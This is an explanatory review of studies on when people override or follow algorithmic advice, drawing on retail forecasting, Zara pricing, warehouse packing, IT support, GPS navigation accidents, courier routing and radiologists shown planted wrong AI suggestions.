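*Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined how planners at a grocery retailer adjusted AI-generated demand forecasts, using a dataset of 30 million forecasts. Planners made large increases more often than large reductions, but the increases were generally inaccurate and the reductions were generally more accurate.

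Other studies of planners have similar findings. In *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2024), planners' reductions typically improved the forecast, especially when large. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) finds that planners misjudge how large an increase should be.

One possible reason is that planners have motives for raising a forecast that have little to do with demand. They may fear an empty shelf or want to support a promotion that a colleague has championed. Fewer people in a company press for a lower forecast, so a planner who makes a large cut probably has a specific reason for it. The studies' results don't establish this explanation.

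A planner's adjustment can improve a forecast even if it adds no information the algorithm lacked. *Forecast value added in demand planning* reports only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant facts unavailable to the algorithm. They seemed to respond instead to cues that were irrelevant or of little value. Statistically correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' biases improved the results. *Light-touch forecasting* proposes asking planners to do less. Its method saved 38% of planning time in an online experiment, and it performs about as well as more traditional methods.

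### Zara's clearance sales

The managers who set clearance prices at Zara, the Spanish fashion retailer, often overrode their software because they were still following an older rule. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca analysed seven of the company's clearance sales in *Believing in Analytics* (2023). One manager per country sets the prices, usually changing them weekly for 10 to 12 weeks. Before Zara introduced the software, managers worked from reports on stock and sales. They tended to cut a price if the item was not selling fast enough to sell out by the end of the sale. They also merged groups of products under a single price to have fewer prices to set.

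The software instead forecasts demand and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue, even if some stock remains unsold. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, it increased clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' bonuses depended on revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations without being forced to.

In the winter 2010 sale, managers in countries where Zara owned the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises followed 46.4%. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended markdown was zero, while the median markdown managers chose was 19.9%.

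These overrides closely matched the old rule. Each extra week a product would take to sell out raised the chance of an override by about 0.9 percentage points, and overrides were also larger for slow-selling products. Zara calculates the time to sell out from current stock and recent sales recorded in its own systems, so an override based on it is unlikely to reflect private information.

For each additional price category in a product group, managers of Zara's own stores became 2.6 points more likely to override, while franchise managers became 1.5 points less likely, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that the managers of Zara's own stores, who all worked at its Spanish headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves to their peers. Franchise managers may have been happier to let the software handle a complicated problem.

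Zara then changed the screen twice. In summer 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of what the stock would have brought in at full price, but this had no clear effect. In summer 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week a year earlier, so that a manager could judge a figure of, say, 43 against last year's 48. Adherence in the franchises then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores.

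The second change had the largest effect on the franchise managers who had followed the software least. Adherence rose by 15 points among the quarter of managers with the lowest initial rates and fell by nearly 5 among the quarter with the highest. Chance could explain part of that pattern, because managers with an unusually low rate in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next. Zara also changed the screen for everyone at once, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the franchises and Zara's own stores would otherwise have followed similar trends.

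Many of the original overrides were probably mistakes. Revenue improved overall as adherence rose, and IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) reports that managers who deviated more earned less revenue. But managers in countries with difficult markets might both deviate more and sell less, and unlike the car-parts retailer, Zara never ignored overrides at random. The rise in adherence shows that managers became more willing to follow the software, but not whether they gave up their bad overrides and kept their good ones.

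### Packing boxes at Alibaba

Some people have no objection to a recommendation but override it because it is too hard to carry out. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, found this in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm there specifies which items workers should put in which box, and in what order, to waste as little space as possible. Workers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, and these departures slowed packing.

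Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of departure from an algorithm's instructions. In an "information deviation", the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. For example, a packer might notice that a padded coat folds flatter than its listed dimensions suggest. In a "complexity deviation", the worker can't or won't carry out the instruction exactly. Ten objects may fit into a small box in theory, but only in one arrangement, so a packer with a queue of orders will use a bigger box.

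The researchers then used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and rebuilt the algorithm to adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. They randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages the new algorithm targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

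A count of overrides would treat the worker who folds the coat the same as the worker who takes the bigger box. The first has found an error in the algorithm's data, but the second may agree that the small box would do. Training people to judge recommendations would not help the second worker, but a more practical instruction would.

### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

Kesavan and Kushwaha later got much better results when they tested a different role for people at a car-parts chain. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) describes the experiment, in which merchants could change the demand forecast that went into an inventory algorithm. Their adjustments raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

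The earlier overrides had cost the retailer 5.77%, and the results may differ because people were allowed to change different things. Buyers in the first experiment vetoed the tool's final decision, while a merchant in the second could enter a supplier's tip as higher expected demand and let the algorithm work out which stores should stock the part. This uses the merchant's private information without requiring them to do the calculation. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override directly, and the software and products may also have differed.

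The second experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products. According to its web appendix, the tenth of products with the highest gross margin (unit sales times profit per unit in the previous year) accounted for 66% of the total gain, and the top two tenths together accounted for 97%. In three of the lower tenths, the adjustments appear to have reduced profit.

This is partly because a better forecast is worth more on a product that earns more. But the merchants also seem to have made better adjustments where more money was at stake. Their changes reduced the average squared forecast error from 2.55 to 1.81 on high-margin products. On low-margin products the error rose from 2.18 to 2.69, although that increase could be due to chance. Among established products, the merchants changed the forecast for 82% of the high-margin ones and 79% of the low-margin ones, so their better results on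 high-margin products did not come from choosing more carefully when to step in.

As in the first experiment, new products benefited most. The merchants reduced the error on the 521 products in their growth stage from 5.98 to 2.35, but on established products only from 2.26 to 2.25. This result is the best evidence in this field that professionals can have a fairly predictable advantage over software.

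However, a more accurate forecast does not always increase profit. The adjustments raised profit more for products from large suppliers than for those from small ones, although the improvement in forecast accuracy was small and statistically unclear for both. Greater accuracy increases profit only if it changes what a store stocks, so a rough forecast can be good enough if it leads to the right choice. Companies that judge their planners only by forecast accuracy may therefore reward the wrong adjustments.

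### Ability against aversion

More experienced staff should be better at finding a tool's mistakes, but they may also be less willing to use it. Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, looked for both effects among 154 IT-support workers at a large Indian technology company. These workers resolve "tickets", which are requests from colleagues with technical problems. Most tickets have a runbook, a set of step-by-step instructions, but finding the right one among more than 7,000 can take half an hour.

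A new tool compared the text of each ticket with the runbooks and listed the likely matches. The worker chose one, checked settings such as the server address, and let the tool carry out the steps. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, though nobody told the workers this. In a four-hour session, most of the workers tried to resolve four tickets by hand and slightly changed versions of the same four with the tool.

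Overall, the tool made no clear difference to the share of tickets resolved. But the least experienced workers, with up to three years in IT, did worse with the tool than by hand. The most experienced, with ten years or more, did about equally well either way. Only workers in between did significantly better with it.

Workers at both ends of the experience range often gave up on a ticket when the tool had offered the right runbook. Allen and Choudhury argue that they did so for opposite reasons, and that the newer workers lacked ability. The tickets these workers gave up on were harder than the ones they attempted, and colleagues at the same level took about nine minutes longer to resolve them. In interviews, the newer workers said that they could not tell whether a suggestion was right, and that doing the job by hand seemed easier than repairing the tool's mistake.

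The veterans gave up on tickets that were no harder than the ones they attempted, so difficulty was probably not the reason. They told interviewers that they knew how the company's systems depended on one another, and that a single label on a screen was too little information to act on. They also felt responsible for the consequences. One worried that a runbook could bring down a key server, a danger he thought an inexperienced employee would never consider. Judges who fear bad press after releasing a defendant are under similar pressure.

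Allen and Choudhury combine the two effects to explain the rise and fall. Ability grows quickly in the first years of a job and then levels off as workers learn less each year, while aversion keeps growing. The benefit of using the tool therefore rises as long as gains in ability outweigh the growth in aversion, and falls once ability has nearly stopped improving. On tickets that workers attempted with the tool, success rose steadily with experience, as expected if aversion is what holds veterans back. This result falls just short of statistical significance in the strictest version of the analysis.

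This account calls for caution because the researchers could not assign experience at random, and senior staff received different tickets from junior staff, although the same rise and fall appeared within the middle grade alone. The analysis of why workers gave up is exploratory. The organisers also made sure the right runbook was always on the list, so giving up on the tool was never the best response, though it might be in ordinary work when none of the suggestions is right. Because the study counted resolved tickets, a veteran's caution could only lower the score, even if it would prevent an expensive failure once a year.

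Both this study and the experiment by Logg and colleagues found experienced people reluctant to use an algorithm's advice, but the IT workers' results suggest that such people may be the best users of a tool once they engage with it. A manager who sees experienced staff reject good advice therefore can't assume they are unable to evaluate it.

### When an override carries information

Knowing something that the software doesn't is not enough to make an adjustment worthwhile. Every adjustment also adds the manager's own errors, and the information has to outweigh them. Kesavan and colleagues set out the condition. Let *e* be the algorithm's error, meaning its forecast minus actual demand, and let *m* be the amount by which the manager changes the forecast. The variance of the error after the change is:

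$$\text{Var}(e+m) = \text{Var}(e) + \text{Var}(m) + 2\,\text{Cov}(e,m)$$

The second term is the noise that the manager adds. The third is negative if the manager tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustments reduce the variance only if:

$$\text{Cov}(e,m) < -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}(m)$$

Suppose an algorithm is always wrong by 10 units, too high half the time and too low the other half, and a manager moves every forecast by 10. If the manager picks the right direction, the error disappears. If not, it doubles to 20, and its square quadruples. The manager therefore has to be right more than 75% of the time to reduce the average squared error. A manager who moves each forecast by 5 units has to be right more than 62.5% of the time. A small adjustment is therefore better when the manager has only a slight hint about demand. If the hint is right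 60% of the time, a change of 2 units reduces the average squared error, but a change of more than 4 increases it.

The merchants in the second car-parts experiment met the condition. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the algorithm's errors, for a net reduction of about 1,770. They changed forecasts by only 0.32 units on average, because increases and reductions nearly cancelled out. This small average change suggests that the improvement didn't come from correcting a constant bias, for example by taking 5% off every figure from software that always forecasts too high. Such a correction is useful, but the company could make it in the software and save the managers' time.

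It is fairly clear that managers have useful information when they know about an event that the system has no information about. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives the examples of a supplier's strike, a weather event or a competitor with supply problems. New products belong in the same category. At the other extreme, managers had little to add about Zara's run-out time, which the company had already calculated.

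Studies disagree about whether human intervention improves forecasts when uncertainty is high. *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and Seifert, 2023), a retail field experiment, found that intervention helped most when the forecast looked far ahead and uncertainty was low, and was least likely to help when the horizon was short and uncertainty high. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, reports that overrides can help when past data are scarce or uncertainty in the environment is high. Uncertainty may refer to different things in the two studies. If demand is hard to predict because the product is new, a manager can learn more by calling a supplier. If it is hard to predict because sales vary randomly from day to day, nobody has information to add, and a manager who reacts to each change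 makes the forecast worse. Neither study settles whether this explains the disagreement.

According to the same summary, overrides do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have incentives that conflict with the company's. A buyer who keeps a slow-selling part to please a supplier may know that the tool is right about demand. Asking managers to explain each override might expose some of these cases, though a buyer could still say that sales are about to pick up.

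Testing the overrides against results is more reliable. For forecasts, a company only needs to keep the original figure, the manager's figure and the eventual sales, as long as shortages haven't held sales down. For decisions such as dropping a product, it has to ignore a random share of the overrides for a while, as the car-parts retailer did. In both cases it should separate the results by type of product, because the retailer's buyers lost it money overall but knew best which new parts would sell.

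## Drivers following route apps

Most drivers are untrained users, since a licence doesn't show that someone knows the roads. Couriers and taxi drivers are the professionals. A driver who rejects a route never learns how long it would have taken, whereas a retailer can ignore some of its buyers' overrides and compare the profits. But unlike buyers and judges, drivers can see some of the software's mistakes as they drive.

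### How an app finds a route

A route app stores its map as a graph, a network in which the points are junctions and the links between them are stretches of road. Each link has a cost, usually the estimated time it takes to drive. If $\hat t_e$ is the estimated time on link *e*, the estimated time for a whole route *P* is:

$$\hat T(P) = \sum_{e \in P} \hat t_e$$

The app recommends the route with the lowest total time. In the textbook method, the software finds it by working outwards from the start, always extending the quickest partial route so far, until the quickest one ends at the destination. This way, it doesn't need to add up the time for every possible route.

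Samson and Sumi (2019) explain in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* that apps estimate traffic from the movements of their users' phones. The app Waze also lets drivers report accidents and road closures. The apps calculate routes reliably, so a bad route usually comes from bad data.

Sometimes the map lacks data. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, distinguish a road's location from its attributes, such as its surface, width and speed limit. If the map has the location but not the surface, the app can rate a muddy track as highly as a paved road. It also still treats a collapsed bridge as a fast link if nobody has deleted it from the map. Traffic data may not reveal the error, because a road that nobody uses has no slow-moving phones on it.

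Traffic estimates can also be out of date or wrong. In Samson and Sumi's study, an app showed heavy traffic on one driver's usual road and suggested a 19-minute detour that it rated about two minutes faster. He took his usual road anyway, found it clear, and finished the trip in about 15 minutes. The researchers suspect that the software had counted cars waiting at a traffic light as congestion.

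Finally, the app may find a good route to the wrong place. In *Zahlen, bitte! 52 "Deaths caused by GPS"*, Borchers mentions a couple on their way to Denmark who ended up in Puttgarten instead of Puttgarden, which is on a different German island.

### What a driver can check

A driver who doesn't know the area can still notice a no-entry sign, a barrier, a road that turns to gravel, or water across the road. Road signs can also show that the destination is wrong. Lin and colleagues cite a driver in Belgium who set out for a nearby railway station and ended up in Croatia, despite passing signs in several languages. But Barry Brown, who has studied drivers' use of GPS, told VOA Learning English that many devices have a small screen showing only the next turn, so drivers don't see the overview that would reveal a wrong destination.

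A driver can't check how long the rejected route would have taken, just as a court can't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. The app may show an estimate for each route before the trip, but the driver is trying to judge whether those estimates are accurate. Comparing the estimate for the chosen route with the actual time doesn't show whether the other route would have been faster. If a trip estimated at 20 minutes takes 30 because of rain, the rain probably slowed the other route too.

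Drivers therefore get quick and clear feedback on dangerous or impassable roads, but almost none on slow ones.

### 158 incidents in the news

Lin and colleagues contacted police departments and safety agencies, but none had a dataset of accidents involving navigation devices. They collected news stories instead, a method borrowed from public health. They searched the news database LexisNexis for English-language articles from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant ones. After removing opinion columns and duplicate accounts of the same event, they had 158 incidents.

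Two team members, both with degrees in geography and computer science, coded each incident by type, seriousness, technological cause and other features. They first coded the same 40 articles to test whether they agreed. Their agreement on the cause was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They left an entry blank when an article gave too little detail.

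The 158 incidents killed 52 people. Ninety were crashes, including 51 that involved only one vehicle. In another 31 incidents the vehicle got stuck, often in a remote area. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42% of the crashes, compared with less than 2% in a representative sample of American crashes. Apps sending large vehicles down small roads could explain the difference, but so could news coverage, because a lorry stuck under a bridge is more likely to be reported than a minor collision at a junction.

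The coders could identify a technological cause in 120 incidents. The last column of the table lists what a driver might have noticed in each kind of case, and is not from their study.

| Technological cause | Incidents | Possible clues for the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incorrect road attributes | 64 | Narrow road, mud, height-limit sign |
| Poor spoken or visual instructions | 18 | Rails, road markings, no-entry sign |
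| Unclear or wrong route preference | 18 | Road getting steadily worse |
| Wrong destination or address | 15 | Place name, distance, direction signs |
| Missing or incorrect roads and other map features | 5 | Barrier, end of the road |

Missing or incorrect data on a road's physical characteristics, such as its width or surface, contributed to 30 incidents, and missing or incorrect data on clearance heights contributed to another 17. Lin and colleagues give the first figure as "over 24%", which is its share of the 120 incidents with a known cause, but it is 19% of all 158 incidents.

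In most of these cases the error was probably visible, but the driver may have had little chance to see it in time. One man, driving at night, was told to turn right where a motorway ramp ran alongside a railway. He turned onto the tracks and continued for ten kilometres, then jumped out before a train destroyed his car. Other drivers may notice an error too late to correct it. A lorry driver, for example, may read a height-limit sign correctly but have nowhere to turn round.

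Other drivers noticed that their route was odd but assumed it was right. People who don't know an area may not be able to tell a good shortcut from a mistake. A woman who drove into a swamp said, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay." A British family took the app's odd route for a clever shortcut and spent four days stuck on a muddy road in Australia.

Of the incidents where the coders could tell whether people were in their home area, 78% involved people outside it. This is weak evidence that people are worse at checking a route in an unfamiliar area, because the coders couldn't tell in 37% of incidents and people use navigation more when they are away from home.

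Some of the incidents may not involve over-reliance. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal ones. In one of these, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, and the recommended route may have been a good one.

Above all, news reports can't show how often drivers notice an error and turn back, because reporters don't cover drivers who see a barrier and take another road. Suppose that all 158 incidents began with a dangerous recommendation. Drivers would have avoided an incident 84% of the time if apps had made 1,000 such recommendations, and 99.98% of the time if they had made a million, and the collection is equally consistent with both figures.

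The sample of news articles also over-represents certain kinds of incident. Newspapers tend to report deaths more than less serious accidents, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, but they may miss fatal accidents in which nobody survived to mention the navigation device. About 97% of the articles came from five English-speaking countries.

A later search of the same database found different problems. The Swiss National Science Foundation's article *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos* describes how Schade, Savino and Schöning found 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which navigation systems had disrupted traffic or created hazards. Half of the disruptions were traffic jams, and a third involved heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads unsuited to them. In such cases the route may suit the driver but be bad for the people who live along it, and the driver has little reason to reject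 it.

The article also describes a hiking trail in Herisau, Switzerland, where cars and delivery trucks keep getting stuck on steep gravel that is closed to vehicles. Drivers can get the information they need from signs there, but some follow the app anyway.

### Rejecting routes in everyday driving

In studies of ordinary trips, drivers are far less obedient. Brown and Eric Laurier put cameras in people's cars for *The Normal, Natural Troubles of Driving with GPS* (2012). They concluded that using a navigation device takes skill, because drivers have to interpret its instructions and cope with odd routes, outdated maps and badly timed directions. But as Samson and Sumi point out, the study required participants to follow the device, so it doesn't show how often people choose to ignore one.

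Samson and Sumi set no such condition. Their 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, recorded 65 trips with a dashboard camera, and most also recorded their phone's screen. The researchers later showed them clips of the moments when they had left the recommended route and asked why. The drivers set off on their own regular route on 28 trips and on the app's route on 37. They departed from the recommendations 153 times and followed them throughout on only 12 trips.

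Drivers sometimes left the recommended route because they had information the app lacked or because of what they could see. Apps sent people to gated communities they could not enter and to roads that were unexpectedly blocked. One driver stayed on a main road because traffic was moving freely, although the app directed him through small residential streets to avoid it. The same driver had learned a pattern in the app's errors. He refused to take a particular street because Waze had sent him there many times and he had ended up stuck.

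Drivers also left the route for reasons unrelated to any error, such as avoiding tolls, dark streets and narrow lanes, or stopping for petrol. One said he would take an unfamiliar route only if it saved at least ten minutes. The app minimises time, so a driver who gives up two minutes for a wider road may agree with its estimate and still be right to override it. Some drivers left the route by accident when they missed a turn.

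Trips on which drivers left the recommended route at least once took an average of 3.11 minutes longer than the app's estimate for that route. Most of the extra time came from eight trips with five or more departures, which averaged 14.63 minutes over the estimate. The other 45 trips averaged 1.07 minutes over. The times varied so much that even the overall average could be due to chance.

The departures also may not have caused the delay. The app's estimate may have been too low for either route, and bad traffic gives drivers more reasons to look for another road. Some departures came at the end of a trip, when the driver was searching for a parking space. Still, none of the drivers thought their departures had made the trip longer, and any who were wrong had no way to find out.

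The drivers followed the app most closely when driving to completely unfamiliar destinations, where they had nothing to compare its advice with. That is often sensible, because someone who doesn't know the roads will rarely find a better route. But they then depend on whatever they can see from the car. People in that position make up most of the cases in Lin and colleagues' collection.

Following an app may also keep drivers from learning the area well enough to check its routes. *Driver Passenger Collaboration as a basis for Human Machine Interface Design* (Antrobus, Burnett and Krehl, 2017) found that drivers guided by a passenger learned more about the route and its landmarks than drivers guided by a satnav.

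People also choose slower roads in larger sets of driving data. In a study described in Discover, about half of drivers' favourite routes were not the optimal ones that navigation devices suggest, and only a third of all their routes minimised travel time. But a driver who takes a slow route has overridden an app only if they saw a faster route and rejected it. Samson and Sumi note that several earlier studies of GPS tracks had no record of whether drivers were using guidance.

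Recent research on compliance has the same difficulty. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who either follow the recommendation or fall back on a familiar or direct route. When the recommended route is also the familiar or direct one, nobody can tell from the trip whether the traveller was following the advice.

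*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) simulated recommendations that account for some drivers refusing them. Average travel time was only 0.2% lower than with recommendations calculated as if every driver would follow them, though the researchers expect a larger benefit in more complex networks. The recommendations were designed to reduce travel time across the whole network, so a driver might have had good reason to refuse one that made their own trip longer. Neither paper measures how real drivers respond.

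### Couriers and taxi drivers

Couriers should be good at spotting bad routes, because they drive the same streets every day and the route affects how long they work. *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery* (Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 2025) cites an earlier finding that 75% of deliveries did not follow the prescribed order. It then examines six months of data on 1.4 million deliveries by couriers in Shanghai.

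The researchers didn't know which navigation tools the couriers had, so at each point in a route they calculated the quickest order for the remaining stops, a version of the "travelling salesman problem", and compared the first stop in that order with the courier's actual next stop. The two matched 47% of the time. The rate was 65% with two packages left, when picking at random would give 50%, and below 30% with 14 or more left.

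Couriers preferred whatever was nearby. In the researchers' statistical model, being the calculated next stop made a location 1.65 times as likely to be chosen, but distance and travel time counted heavily against it. The calculated stop loses its advantage over a nearer one when it is further away, in both distance and time, by a fraction Δ such that:

$$0.501 = (1.265 + 0.318)\,\ln(1+\Delta)$$

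This gives a Δ of about 0.37, so a courier is more likely to choose the nearer stop once the calculated one is over 37% further. Distance mattered more than time, even though time is what couriers are short of. Couriers seem to prefer immediate gains, and they may avoid a plan that is hard to carry out, as the Alibaba packers did when they chose a bigger box.

The routes the couriers drove had predicted travel times a median of 54% longer than those of the calculated best routes. Actual times exceeded the predictions by a median of 51%, which Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul take as a sign that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the algorithm. That conclusion is doubtful, because the predictions could have been too low. Their model explained only about 60% of the variation in speed on new data.

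The calculation also leaves out much of what couriers know. They may avoid streets near schools in the morning, or visit an office when someone will be there to accept the package. A longer route could be better if fewer deliveries fail.

Experienced and inexperienced couriers matched the calculated stop about equally often, but inexperienced couriers lost more time when they departed from it. Similarly, the better bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues but with better results. Local knowledge is a plausible reason for the difference among couriers, since they usually return to the same area. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a 2019 study by Mao and colleagues in which drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. Another possible reason is that slower couriers leave the job sooner. Even experienced couriers don't seem to have saved time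 by departing from the calculated stop, at least by the researchers' measure.

Amazon and DHL are trying to build drivers' habits into their route recommendations. This could use drivers' local knowledge without requiring each driver to override the software, as the car-parts merchants did when they changed a forecast. But the companies would have to separate useful habits from drivers' preference for whatever is closest.

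The best evidence on taxi drivers concerns software that suggests where to cruise for customers, not how to reach an address. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2021) found that such software reduced the time drivers spent searching by an average of 5%. In a later version of the paper, Kanazawa and colleagues report that only low-skilled drivers benefited, which narrowed the productivity gap between them and high-skilled drivers by 14%.

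The skilled drivers may already have known where the customers were and so learned nothing new from correct advice. The result doesn't show whether they could spot wrong advice. It also doesn't show that low-skilled drivers judged the tool well, since many of them didn't use it even though it could have helped. AlphaGalileo's *AI narrows the productivity gap*, a press release on the study, reports that the researchers suspect a reluctance to adopt new technology.

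Neither study compares professionals with ordinary drivers on the same wrong route. A courier who knows a district probably has an advantage there over a tourist, but an ordinary resident may have the same advantage. Outside that district, the courier may know no more than anyone else. Samson and Sumi mention an Uber driver who hesitated when Waze sent him into another city. He knew from experience that the city's rules might bar his car from the road that day, but he wasn't sure whether they did.

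### The bridge in Hickory

On 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson drowned after his Jeep went off a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina. He was driving home from his daughter's birthday party, and his family says he was following Google Maps. The family filed a negligence suit against Google in Wake County Superior Court in September 2023 (Schoenbaum, Associated Press, 2023).

By the hindsight definition this is over-reliance, but it is much less clear that Paxson could have known the bridge was missing. It was dark and raining, so the gap was harder to see than in daylight. According to SAN's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*, the family is also suing the owners of the land and claims there were no signs or barriers. If so, the road would have looked ordinary until he was very close to the drop.

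Paxson also had no private information about the bridge. NewsNation's *Family sues Google after father drives off bridge to his death* reports that he was new to the area and that the bridge had washed out in a flood in 2013. Someone who had lived nearby for years might have known this and turned round even without seeing the damage.

In September 2020, two years earlier, a resident had used the "suggest an edit" feature in Google Maps to warn that it was sending drivers over the collapsed bridge, according to her emails in court documents described by Schoenbaum. Google confirmed in November 2020 that it had received her report and was reviewing the change. According to the lawsuit, Google did nothing more. Google expressed sympathy for the family and said that it was reviewing the lawsuit.

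These are mostly one side's allegations, and it is unclear whether a court has ruled on them or the parties have settled. But if the emails are accurate, someone without professional training noticed the mistake and reported it through the proper channel. Her local knowledge could protect other drivers only if Google corrected the map or someone blocked the road.

### Better maps and warnings

Better map data would prevent some errors that drivers can't reliably catch. Lin and colleagues suggest that companies should not add a road to the network until they know at least its surface and clearance height. They also want apps to account for the vehicle and the weather. After 20 centimetres of rain in a day, for example, an app shouldn't send an ordinary car down a dirt road, but it could still recommend that road to someone whose car can manage it.

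Many navigation devices display a reminder at startup to pay attention to the surroundings. Lin and colleagues consider such blanket warnings ineffective and propose more specific ones. Navigation software often "snaps" a car's position to the nearest mapped road, which can hide the fact that the car is on a railway line beside the road. If the measured position stays slightly off the road for a short time, a check is worth making, and the app could prompt the driver to look around and confirm that the car is in the right place.

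Signs and barriers protect people whether or not they use an app, as long as drivers obey them. They are less useful against unwanted through traffic. Savino told SNSF that closing one neighbourhood's streets tends to move the cars to the next. His team suggests giving drivers more information about a route, so that a lorry driver could choose to spend ten more minutes in traffic rather than drive down a quiet residential street.

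Samson and Sumi recommend that apps show the estimated time on a driver's usual roads, which would make it easier to decide whether a new route is worth taking. An app often has data from other people who drove the rejected route at about the same time, so after the trip it could also tell the driver how long they took.

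## Clinicians of different experience given wrong AI advice

Medicine offers the clearest test of whether experience helps people catch a mistaken recommendation. Researchers can give a student, a junior doctor and a specialist the same image with the same wrong advice, then compare their answers with a diagnosis experts have already agreed on. The researchers know which advice is wrong, often because they wrote it themselves, whereas in research on bail and driving this is usually unclear.

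Comparisons between more and less experienced clinicians may not isolate the effect of experience, because researchers can't assign it at random and doctors who stay in a specialty may differ from those who leave it. Most of the experiments also replace the patient with a picture or a page of notes, so doctors lack the private information they would get from examining someone.

### Mammograms with planted errors

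*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. They gave each mammogram a category from BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images that doctors use to decide what to do next. A higher category generally means a stronger suspicion of cancer. The suggested categories actually came from the researchers. The suggestions for the first 10 mammograms were all right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

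According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists had read mammograms for an average of five months, the moderately experienced for 13 months and the very experienced for almost 11 years.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
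| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice hurt every group, but it hurt the very experienced least. All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so the very experienced weren't simply distrusting the system in general. They departed from right advice 18% of the time and found the correct category 45.5% of the time when the advice was wrong. For the inexperienced, both figures were about 20%, so there is little sign that they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones. They may have rejected more than 20% of the wrong suggestions, since a reader can reject one wrong category and still choose another.

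Readers would have been right on 70% of the last 40 mammograms if they had copied every suggestion. If the accuracy figures for right advice also hold for those 40, the inexperienced readers got about 62% of them right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so only the very experienced did as well as they would have by copying.

The groups also differed when the system suggested too high a category, an error that can lead to needless tests. The researchers measured how strongly these suggestions biased the ratings, and the average was 4.0 for inexperienced clinicians, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

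Sánchez (2026) explains in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the first 10 mammograms were used to establish the system's credibility before the errors began. Software that errs in 30% of cases, as this system did afterwards, would get ten in a row right less than 3% of the time. A radiologist who noticed that the early suggestions were good therefore had reason to think the system was much more accurate than that. Following the later errors was over-reliance by the hindsight definition, but some of it was a sensible response to misleading evidence. Inexperienced radiologists had even more reason to defer, since their median rating was nine out of ten for the system's accuracy and two out of ten for their own skill, according to Diagnostic Imaging.

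The experiment is a limited guide to what happens in hospitals. Sánchez notes that 12 planted errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the readings. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Frequent errors give an alert reader more chances to become suspicious, so a system that rarely errs might mislead people more often when it does. On the other hand, a radiologist may look harder at a mammogram when a patient is waiting for the result.

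How much experience matters in practice also depends on how often the system is wrong. If it erred on 20 mammograms in 1,000 and readers responded to each error as they did in the experiment, very experienced readers would get about nine of the 20 right and inexperienced readers about four, a difference of five mammograms in 1,000.

Another weakness is that the radiologists never read the mammograms without advice. The 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the others, which would explain some of the drop in accuracy. The average for the very experienced group is also uncertain because the group had only five people.

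*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a study in which nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the software marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the software and 23.3% with it. The shares were 60.0% and 46.7% for moderately experienced readers, and 63.3% both times for very experienced readers.

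The three groups were therefore about equally good at dismissing these features when they worked alone, and differed only when the software gave them wrong advice. This suggests that resisting wrong advice takes more than the ability to read the scan, perhaps confidence in one's own reading. But each percentage is based on just 30 readings.

Advice can also mislead by leaving something out. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. Some may never have formed an opinion they could have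 defended against the AI's. The researchers deliberately included many errors here too.

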